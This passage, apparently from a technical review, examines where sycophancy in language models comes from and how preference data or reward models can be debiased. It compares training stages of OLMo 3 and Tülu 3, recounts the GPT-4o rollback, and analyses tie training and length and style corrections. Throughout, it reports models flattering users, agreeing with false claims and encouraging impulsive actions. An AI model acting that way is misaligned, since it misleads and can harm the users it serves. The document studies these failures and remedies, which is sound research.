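In every comparison, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. The largest increases in social sycophancy came with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to write like an assistant.

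The 92% figure understates the contribution of preference training on the opinion test, because even a neutral model would score 50%. Counting only agreement above 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% as much before preference training as after it. This still supports the main conclusion, but leaves a larger role for preference training.

The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. One part of ELEPHANT uses Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be at fault. On these posts, preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to validate the person's feelings (from 74% to 88%) and to avoid direct guidance (from 66% to 84%), but less likely to accept the person's framing of the situation (from 88% to 71%).

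Yang and colleagues also looked for sources of sycophancy in the training data. They took the difference between a model's activations when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, then measured how far the training examples pointed in the agreeing direction. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training had similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from supervised fine-tuning.

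The comparison of volume gives limited information because the gap between chosen and rejected answers matters more in preference training than their average score. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones. The measure may also pick up a cheerful style, since high-scoring datasets often contained words such as "glad" and "fun". In OLMo 3, adding the direction to the activations raised the sycophancy score only from 27.2 to 28.0 on a 100-point scale, although subtracting it reduced the score to 16.2.

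### How far the two studies conflict

The headline conclusions seem incompatible. Blank and colleagues present sycophancy as emerging during DPO, while Yang and colleagues find that most of it is there beforehand. But both tested the same versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and their measurements are much closer than their conclusions. The important difference is whether the user names a wrong answer, as in every SycEval rebuttal:

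| Model | Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| OLMo 3 | Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 | Yang and colleagues, SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 | Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 | Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 | Yang and colleagues, SycEval | 50.9% | 45.1% |

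Tülu 3 shows a decrease on all three tests. OLMo 3 shows a large increase only when the user names no answer. When Blank and colleagues named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in almost every time, so the rate had little room to rise. That does not explain the small increase on SycEval, where the rate started at 60.5%. SycEval uses different questions and adds invented arguments and citations to some of its rebuttals, which may also affect the result.

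OLMo 3 almost always accepted a wrong answer that the user named even before DPO, so its sycophancy did not begin at that stage. But preference training still mattered for this model. During DPO, its score rose on all three benchmarks used by Yang and colleagues and more than doubled on the main test by Blank and colleagues. The Tülu 3 experiment with new answers shows that the effect of preference training can depend on who wrote the preference data, even when the model and prompts stay the same.

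OLMo 3's preference labels came mainly from GPT-4.1 or were based on which model wrote each response, and Tülu 3's came from a GPT judge, so neither study can show whether people's preference for agreement makes models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues add that frontier models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data. Those models had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy learned during supervised fine-tuning might originally come from preferences too.

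### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

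OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights affect the result. The sycophantic update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how memory and newer data were used. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the sycophancy.

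User feedback that does little harm at a low weight can change a model's behaviour considerably at a higher one. Suppose that the primary signal scores corrections 0.6 points above agreement with a false claim, while user feedback scores agreement 1 point above corrections. Suppose also that the starting model agrees 20% of the time and beta is 0.1. If feedback has 20% of the total weight, the best model agrees 1.5% of the time. It agrees 27% of the time if feedback has 40% of the weight, and 65% of the time if feedback has 50%.

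OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in tone and style, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

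This account makes it plausible that user approval contributed to the sycophancy, but it doesn't establish the cause. OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the feedback signal while keeping the other changes. The rollback reversed all of them at once. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from pairwise comparisons, because users rate one answer without seeing an alternative.

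The case provides even less evidence about whether style or agreement was responsible. Users may have rewarded warmth, validation or agreement with their views, and OpenAI didn't publish the ratings or answers that would help distinguish these. It also didn't report sycophancy rates before and after each training stage, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour was present before the new feedback signal was added.

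## Controlling style in the preference data

Developers can reduce a model's reliance on style by changing the preference pairs without changing the training method. One approach is to add pairs of equally good answers in different styles, labelled so that neither style wins more often. In small artificial tests, this made models rely much less on irrelevant features. Its inventors have not yet tested it on sycophancy, and it only works if someone can tell when two answers are equally good.

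### Tie training

Moya and colleagues call this method tie training. Developers collect ties and either pick the chosen answer in each at random or add each pair twice, once with each label. They then train on the ties and the ordinary pairs together, using the same loss as before. For the question about Australia's capital, a tie could pair the plain correction with the warm one.

Opposite labels might seem to cancel out and teach the model nothing. They don't, because pairs that the model ranks wrongly have a larger effect on it. Suppose a reward model scores the warm correction 1 point above the plain one. A label that favours the warm answer pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.27, while a label that favours the plain answer pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. If $z$ is the score difference, the loss for the two labels together and its derivative are

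$$\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}) + \log(1+e^{z}), \qquad \ell'(z) = \sigma(z)-\sigma(-z) = \tanh(z/2).$$

The derivative has the same sign as $z$, so training moves the difference toward zero and stops there. The two answers have the same substance features, so in the weighted-sum model only a change in the style weights can shrink the difference.

The first dataset in the worked example of leakage and mean bias had no wrong labels, but training on it still gave entries of 0.67 for substance and 0.27 for style. Now suppose that 30% of the pairs are ties with style differences of +2 or −2. The ties have an average difference of zero, so they add nothing to $m$, but they do add to the average squared style difference in $S$:

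$$m = 0.7\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.56\\0.42\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = 0.7\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.3\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.35\\0.35&1.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving for $S^{-1}m$ gives 0.76 for substance and 0.08 for style. The next table shows other mixtures. The last column uses the reward weights, which are twice these entries, to compare the score of a plain answer with that of an answer that is warmer by 1 and worse by 0.2. A negative number means that the reward model prefers the worse answer:

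| Ties in the data | Style difference in the ties | Substance | Style | Lead of the better, plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 10% | ±2 | 0.72 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| 30% | ±1 | 0.72 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| 30% | ±2 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 50% | ±2 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The effect depends on the square of the style difference, so 10% ties with large differences do about as much as 30% ties with differences half the size. The style weight never reaches zero, because the ordinary pairs still favour warmth. Ties also reduce a penalty on style. In the third dataset, where the reward model learned to penalise warmth, 30% ties with differences of ±2 change the style weight from −0.53 to −0.16.

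A more obvious remedy is to add pairs in which the better answer has less of the unwanted style, such as a plain correction chosen over a warm agreement. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by three of the method's four inventors, calls these aimed preferences. They reduce a small style weight faster than ties do, but they have no natural stopping point, so too many would make the model averse to warmth. Developers also have to know which feature to target, whereas varied ties can reduce the weight on features nobody has thought of, as long as the tied answers differ in them.

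Tie training affects sycophancy only through the features that differ between the tied answers. If a model agrees more often because its agreeing answers are warmer, tied pairs of warm and plain corrections can stop this. But both answers in each pair correct the user, so the pairs don't teach the model whether to agree. If raters prefer agreement with false claims, developers still need ordinary pairs in which the correction wins.

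### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on an artificial task. They generated descriptions of pairs of hotels and used DPO to train a language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend the better one. Price, distance from the convention centre, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees did not matter, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value.

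The researchers then tested the model on hotels with the same correlations, with no correlations, and with the correlations reversed. They also trained versions with added ties equal to 30% of the data. The ties were only approximately equal in value, and their labels were random:

| Training data | Same correlations | No correlations | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
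| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties with large differences raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlations were reversed, without reducing it on hotels like those in training. However, the models trained with ties also saw more data. The inventors reply that both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, yet the ties with large differences helped more. They did in the reversed test, where they raised accuracy by 23 points and the ties with small differences raised it by 13, but the two kinds performed almost equally in the test without correlations. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs instead of ties would have shown how much of the gain came from extra training.

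The test on a small neural network makes extra data a less likely explanation, because adding more ordinary pairs had not helped in that test. When ties made up a quarter of the 32,000 pairs, the network's accuracy on data with reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%.

It is also odd that the last version of the hotel model did better with reversed correlations (87%) than with none (83%). A small positive weight remaining on the irrelevant details could explain this. If those details are almost perfectly reversed, they narrow the better hotel's lead but rarely overturn it, while random details can overturn a close comparison. A small negative weight would produce the same pattern.

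The experiment shows that tie training can work in a language model, but its setup is far from ordinary preference training. The model has only about a billion parameters, the text comes from templates, and the correlation is much stronger than it is for most style cues in human data. The irrelevant details are also facts about hotels, which a model may process differently from the tone of an answer.

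### Choosing the most useful ties

The derivative $\tanh(z/2)$ is zero when $z$ is zero, so a tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning*, by a team that includes three of tie training's inventors, uses this fact to find the ties that matter most. The simpler of its two methods has four steps:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs.
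2. Compute the difference between the two implicit rewards in each candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest differences, whichever answer scores higher.
4. Label these ties at random and train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

Under the paper's assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $z\tanh(z/2)$, so a tie with a difference of 2 has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.5. The main assumption is that style varies in the same way in ties as in ordinary pairs. Individual ties can still help less than expected, and some even increase the reliance on style, because changing one style weight affects the others.

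The second method estimates each tie's effect from the gradients and curvature of the loss. It takes more computation, and it performed about as well as the simple method on one language task and worse on the other.

Both tasks used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The first was a new version of the hotel task with seven irrelevant details, so its results are not comparable with those above. In the second, the better answer was the safe reply to a potentially harmful request, and the researchers usually inserted more blue diamond emojis into it than into the unsafe reply. Each tie paired a safe reply with a copy that had no emojis. A model's answer counted as correct when it gave the better reply the higher implicit reward:

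| Task | Ties added | Reversed correlations | No correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | None | 30.5% | 73.4% |
| | 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| | 500 with the largest differences | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| | All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Emojis | None | – | 71.1% |
| | 500 at random | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| | 500 with the largest differences | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| | All 2,000 | 75.5% | 84.0% |

A carefully selected quarter of the ties gave most of the benefit. Accuracy also rose in the test without correlations, so the models had not simply learned the opposite shortcut. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 62.6% with 500 selected ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones.

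In the emoji task, the correction lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training, from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with all of them. This is expected, because emojis did help to predict the better reply in those pairs. A developer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs would conclude that the ties had made the model worse.

The researchers also tried adding the ties to a model that had already completed DPO. With all 2,000 ties, this model reached 80.2% on the reversed hotel test, compared with 95.3% for a model trained with the ties from the original starting point. The average squared score difference between tied answers was 32.75 when the ties were added after DPO, 0.48 when they were included from the start, and 27.38 for the model trained without ties. Ties therefore seem to work better as part of the main training run than when added afterward, at least in these small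 models.

Developers still have to create ties before they can select among them. In all these tests, the researchers knew the irrelevant feature and could change it exactly. If users report that a finished model is too wordy, developers know which feature to vary, but *Selective Tie Learning* does not show how to build useful ties for a feature that nobody has identified.

### Reversing the labels of style-only pairs

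Some preference data already contain many pairs of answers that differ only in style, yet one is labeled as better. Yamamoto and Kawahara found this with their questions about new documents. Their method, Style-Debiased DPO, finds these pairs and swaps the chosen and rejected answers.

An AI judge scores how well each rejected answer agrees with the facts, from 0 to 1. Pairs with a score below 0.5 have a factual difference and keep their labels. The others are reversed. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a factual difference and $z$ is the score of the originally chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the losses are

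$$-\log\sigma(z) \;\text{ for factual pairs}, \qquad -\frac{p}{1-p}\log\sigma(-z) \;\text{ for style-only pairs}.$$

The weight $p/(1-p)$ makes the two groups' effects on style cancel at the start of training. For example, if 100 of 300 pairs have a factual difference, the weight is 0.5. The 100 factual pairs push the model toward the style of the chosen answers, and the 200 reversed style-only pairs each push it away with half the strength. Discarding the style-only pairs would not remove the effect on style, because the factual pairs differ in style too.

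Yamamoto and Kawahara tested the method in two settings. In one, a model answered multiple-choice questions about long stories from memory. In the other, it had to give the fact that was true in a particular period, such as which team a footballer played for:

| Test | Model | Before preference training | Standard DPO | Style-Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3 8B | 56.2% | 56.0% | 59.2% |
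| Changing facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Changing facts | Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Changing facts | Gemma 4 E2B | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

On changing facts, standard DPO made all three models worse and Style-Debiased DPO made them better. Removing the style-only pairs instead of reversing them gave 55.8% on the stories, so the reversal seems to matter. But the gain on the stories is less certain than it looks in the table, which reports the best checkpoint for each DPO method. Over three runs, Style-Debiased DPO averaged 58.6% at its best checkpoints but 56.8% at the end of training, which is barely above the starting level.

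The method also changed the style it was meant to leave alone. The average answer about the stories grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end of training. By then, 14% of answers exceeded 1,000 words, often by repeating a sentence. The rejected answers in the training data were two to three and a half times as long as the chosen ones, so reversing the labels rewarded length.

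The two groups balance only at the start, which may explain the growth. Once the model has learned the facts, the factual pairs have less effect. If the facts put a pair's chosen answer ahead by 2 points, that pair's push falls from 0.50 to 0.12. The model has no facts to learn from the reversed pairs, so they keep pushing it toward the rejected style.

The two-feature model shows where this leads. Suppose that the factual pairs have the same substance differences as in the worked example, that every originally chosen answer is ahead by 1 in style, and that the two groups have equal total weight. The entries of $S^{-1}m$ then depend on how the style-only pairs are labelled:

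| Labels of the style-only pairs | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Reversed | 1.18 | −0.47 |

Under the small-score approximation, training with random labels ends with some preference for the chosen style, and training with reversed labels ends with a preference for the rejected one. Yamamoto and Kawahara use a low learning rate to keep the model closer to its starting point, where the balance holds better. They suggest mixing random and reversed labels but have not compared the alternatives.

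Longer answers may also have helped with the stories, because the model began to recall the plot before choosing an option, so the improvement there is not clearly due to less reliance on style. Length explains less of the result on changing facts, where Gemma's answers still averaged about 10 words and its accuracy rose the most.

The calibrated weight depends on the assumption that the style difference is the same in every pair. If it were twice as large in the style-only pairs, their effect on the model's style preference would be twice that of the factual pairs, and the model would learn to avoid the chosen style from the first step. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that mixing multiple-choice and free-text answers left an imbalance of less than 0.5%, but they acknowledge that the wide variation in answer length also violates the assumption. Tie training with random labels does not need this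 assumption, because neither answer in a tie wins on average, however large the difference between them.

### Neutral pairs, minimal revisions and matched writers

RRM (robust reward model), a method by Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues (2025), creates ties without rewriting anything. *Selective Tie Learning* describes RRM as taking two answers written for other prompts and labeling them as a tie for the current one. For the question about Australia's capital, the two answers might be a long, nicely formatted recipe and a short note about tax. Neither helps the user, so a reward model shouldn't prefer the recipe for its formatting.

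These neutral pairs are easy to make and need no list of irrelevant features, but their responses differ in content as well as style. Labeling the recipe and the tax note as equal may therefore also reduce the weight on good qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as clear reasoning. *Selective Tie Learning* notes that its theory does not cover such pairs, and it did not test them. These pairs are also unlikely to teach a model much about sycophancy directly, because an answer to another question neither accepts nor corrects the user's claim.

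In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), which keeps the two answers in an ordinary preference pair similar. A stronger model makes minimal improvements to a weaker model's answer. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. For example, changing "Yes, the capital is Sydney" to "No, the capital is Canberra" leaves the model being trained with little to learn except the correction.

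However, the stronger model writes every revision, so its habits appear only in chosen answers. If it adds a polite phrase each time, that phrase perfectly predicts which answer was chosen. A small difference has less influence early in training than a large one, but it is a reliable cue if it is consistent. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, DPO on revised answers reduced sycophancy much further than the first DPO run, which used other chosen answers. This is encouraging for revision, but the revised answers may also have had better content, so the result does not isolate the effect of style.

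Developers can also take both answers from the same model, so that the label doesn't simply identify the writer, which it did in much of OLMo 3's data. For its emoji task, *Selective Tie Learning* kept only pairs in which one model wrote both replies. In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, one model's correct and incorrect solutions were similar in length. When Yamamoto and Kawahara instead paired reference answers with another model's answers, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of the pairs about the stories.

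Taking both answers in a pair from the same model does not remove every style cue, since a model may be more confident when it is right or warmer when it agrees with the user. It also rules out pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, which is an inexpensive way to get differences in quality. Developers could combine the approaches, for example by using one model's good and bad answers as ordinary pairs, then adding pairs that match each good answer with a style-only rewrite and are labeled as ties.

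### Checking that two answers are equally good

The simplest way to get ties is to let human raters declare them. The inventors of tie training believe some companies already do this but leave the tied pairs out of training. They also suggest asking a model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or AI judges check the result.

However, a hurried rater may call two answers equal only because they can't tell which is correct. Training on that label teaches the model to treat a true statement and a false one as equally good. This risk is highest for plausible falsehoods, which sycophantic answers also tend to repeat.

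AI judges can also miss factual differences. Yamamoto and Kawahara scored the factual agreement of 26,291 multiple-choice pairs about the stories in two ways. When the judge saw only the question and the two answers, it gave 89.2% of the pairs a score of at least 0.7. When it also saw the original story, that share fell to 57.6%, and the share of pairs judged to have a factual difference rose from about 11% to 33%.

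Some of this change comes from stricter scoring. The second prompt also covered nuance and the story's key phrases, and the researchers lowered the score of answers that shared less wording with the story than the reference answer did. A correct paraphrase could therefore lose points for its style. The researchers did not check the scores against human judgements, so the true number of factual differences is unknown.

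Mechanical edits are the safest way to change style without changing content. Removing every emoji or bold marker leaves the words unchanged, and adding a fixed greeting does not alter the claim that follows. Changing tone or length usually requires a model to rewrite the answer, which can easily change the substance, as happened with the longer answer about exercise in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

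How much such changes matter depends on whether they are systematic. The next table returns to the dataset with 30% ties and style differences of ±2, but lets the tied answers differ in substance by 0.4, half the average difference in the ordinary pairs:

| True quality of the tied answers | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Warmer answer better or worse by 0.4, equally often | 0.71 | 0.09 |
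| Warmer answer always worse by 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Warmer answer always better by 0.4 | 0.76 | −0.02 |

Random errors do little harm, which fits the claim by Moya and colleagues that near-ties work almost as well as exact ones. Consistent errors do more harm. If warm rewrites usually omit an important correction, labelling them as ties trains the model to treat warmth as making up for the omission, and more than half of the benefit to the style weight disappears. If longer rewrites usually add useful detail, labelling them as ties can train the model to penalise length.

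Developers can look for such patterns by listing and comparing the claims and recommendations in both answers. Checking both answers against a reliable source also matters, because they may share an error or omission. When a rewrite has changed the content, developers can fix the rewrite, discard the pair, or have someone judge which answer is better and use the pair as an ordinary comparison. The last option is risky when the answers are very close in quality, because a judge with a slight preference for warmth will tend to pick the warmer one.

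Ties can be only as accurate as the best judgement available to check them. In the comments on the tie-training post, a reader imagines labels based on quick impressions, which correlate 0.8 with true quality, and a slower assessment, which correlates 0.95. Ties chosen using the slower assessment could make the model rely less on whatever impresses a hurried rater. The inventors agree but add that tie training can't take a model beyond the slower assessment, so a falsehood that also deceives careful judges would remain.

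## Correcting the reward or the training objective

Developers can also leave the preference pairs as they are and correct the reward model or the training loss. Several corrections work well for features that are easy to label, such as length and bold text. Agreement is harder to correct, because a reward model should stop favouring it only when the user is wrong. The most direct remedy is to score sycophancy separately and penalise it, but this requires a reliable way to detect sycophancy.

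The methods differ in what developers have to supply and in which part of training they change:

| Method | What developers supply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | A penalty per token | The reward or the DPO loss |
| Separate length score | The length of each answer | The reward model's last layer and loss |
| Removing a direction | Answers with and without the feature | The activations of a finished reward model |
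| Information-theoretic training | A label for each pair, such as which answer is longer | The reward model's loss |
| Representation learning | A label for each answer | The features available to the reward model |
| Confounder adjustment | A record of the conditions under which raters chose | The DPO loss |
| Agreement penalty | An agreement detector and a list of prompts with false claims | The reward |
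| Rubric | A list of behaviours and a judge to score them | The whole reward |

### Length penalties

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, an answer that is 400 tokens longer than another loses 0.4 points. In an otherwise even comparison, this lowers its predicted chance of winning from 50% to 40%.

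In 2024, Park, Rafailov and colleagues built a length penalty into DPO. The formula follows from the earlier derivation of DPO. With the penalty in the RLHF objective, the best model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ adds $\alpha|y|$ to the implicit reward, so the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y^+|-|y^-|\big)\right).$$

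Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the expression in brackets starts at 1 instead of 0, and the pair's weight in the first update is 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen.

A fixed length penalty penalizes padding and useful detail equally. It is also appropriate only if the reward model overvalues length. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested on mathematics did not, so a penalty would make their error worse.

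Length penalties have had mixed results. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two language models by reinforcement learning with a length penalty of 0.001. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 61.4% on nine benchmarks, against 62.8% for the baseline. Its mathematics score fell from 83.9% to 76.0%, while its reading comprehension score rose from 66.5% to 78.9%. The other model, which had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, improved slightly, from 55.7% to 56.5%.

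The length-controlled version of DPO did somewhat better. On a set of difficult user prompts, it raised Llama's win rate against the base model from 44.1% to 46.6% and shortened its answers from 701 to 691 tokens. Li and colleagues ran these comparisons to evaluate their own method, so the results may understate how well length penalties can work.

### A separate score for length

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two final layers. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training applies the usual loss to the sum of the two scores, so the length score can absorb whatever part of the labels length explains. The main terms of the loss are

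$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_Q+\Delta_L) + \alpha\Big(\big|\rho(r_Q,|y|)\big| - \rho(r_L,|y|)\Big),$$

where $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_L$ are the differences between the chosen and rejected answers on each score, and $\rho$ is the correlation with length. The second term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's correlation toward 1. Developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score alone.

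Li and colleagues object that a correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If short and long answers score 1 and medium ones score 0, the correlation can be zero even though length completely determines the score.

A zero correlation between reward and length may also be the wrong target. Suppose quality and length, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.5. A perfect reward equals quality, so its correlation with length is also 0.5. Subtracting half the length from the reward brings the correlation to zero, but the new reward penalises the longer of two equally good answers.

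### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct finished reward models without retraining them. To find the direction that represents length, they take the concise and verbose correct solutions from their mathematics test and record the reward model's final hidden state for each, from which its last layer computes the score. Subtracting the average for the concise solutions from the average for the verbose ones, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $p$. The correction removes the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along this direction:

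$$h' = h - \eta\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The strength $\eta$ is usually 1, which removes that part completely. If the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, the correction with $\eta = 1$ is equivalent to replacing the weights $w$ with $w - (w\cdot p)\,p$.

The result of removing a direction depends on whether it contains only the unwanted feature. In the first dataset of the worked example on leakage and mean bias, the reward weights were 1.33 for substance and 0.53 for warmth. Removing a direction that represents only warmth leaves weights of 1.33 and 0. But if the warm answers used to find the direction were also better in substance, the direction might be 0.6 in substance and 0.8 in warmth. Removing it would leave weights of 0.60 and −0.45, so the reward would lose more than half of its weight on substance and would penalize warmth.

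The method worked well for length, narrowing the gap between concise and verbose solutions both in reward models that overvalued length and in those that undervalued it. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised long solutions, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31.

Fein and colleagues also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers. On general instructions, with directions recalculated from similar prompts, the average size of the correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, most of the length bias disappeared, with the correlation falling from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

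Correcting for length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues counted a loss of less than 5 points as acceptable. That limit is generous, since the top five reward models on the benchmark are all within about 5 points of each other.

Confidence needed more care. The researchers removed the directions associated with the three confidence labels and repeated their calibration test. The table shows the correlation between preferred label and correctness at each strength:

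| Reward model | No correction | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed most of the useful signal from the two best-calibrated models, so developers have to tune the strength for each reward model using questions with known answers.

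The method worked poorly for agreement, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced it with users who were right, or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations. A single direction is also poorly suited to the problem because it changes the reward for agreement by the same amount for every prompt, while the reward model needs to reward agreement when the user is right and penalise it when the user is wrong.

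They expect the writing styles of particular language models to be just as hard to remove. They think the style signal is entangled with content and comes from several sources that vary with the prompt, so one correction cannot work for all prompts. Suitable examples are also difficult to collect. Researchers can add a hedge to an answer without changing the rest, but rewriting an answer in Qwen's style would probably change its content too.

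### Information-theoretic training

Li and colleagues propose a method called DIR, which replaces correlation with mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. For each preference pair, developers record a label $b$, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Training then aims to maximise

$$I(\text{prediction};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \mu\, I(\text{prediction};\, b),$$

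where the prediction is the reward model's choice between the two answers and $\mu$ is the weight on removing the bias.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly. The ordinary reward-model loss takes the place of the first. For the second, a small classifier $q$ predicts $b$ from $H$, the difference between the hidden states of the two answers. The following quantity, which is an upper bound on the information if the classifier is accurate enough, measures how much $H$ reveals:

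$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b\mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b'\mid H)\big].$$

Here $b'$ is the label of another pair drawn at random. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the value is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the value is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the label is harder to predict from the hidden states.

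This target is less strict than a zero correlation between score and length. It allows longer answers to win more often, as long as the hidden states do not distinguish pairs in which the longer answer won from pairs in which it lost. But if longer answers also win by larger margins in quality, even a perfect reward carries information about length, and the penalty works against that reward. The penalty can also address unknown relationships, but only for features that developers have named, so it does not reduce unlabeled biases.

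The correlation between reward and length in RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, though part of it may be legitimate because it covers answers to different prompts. The language models trained on the corrected rewards improved more clearly. Average accuracy on the nine benchmarks was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline 62.8%) and 59.3% for the second model (baseline 55.7%). Adding the same term to DPO raised Llama's win rate from 44.1% to 49.1%, and Llama's answers were slightly shorter than with length-controlled DPO.

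DIR's best result was on formatting. As in *From Lists to Emojis*, Li and colleagues added a small number of pairs that favoured bold text or lists to the training data. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose in three of the four categories of a general benchmark and fell in the fourth, from 98.3% to 93.0%.

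### Learning features without the bias

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents CARD, which separates spurious features from the rest before training the reward model. The method assumes that each text comes from two groups of hidden features. The spurious features, $Z_S$, vary with a known label $S$, such as whether the text contains a certain phrase. The remaining features, $Z_C$, are independent of that label.

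In the first stage, an encoder network compresses each text $T$ into estimates of both groups, and a decoder network reconstructs the text from them. With weights $\kappa$ and $\eta$, the loss is

$$\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T\mid Z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \kappa\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(Z\mid S)\big) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{HSIC}(Z_C,S)\big].$$

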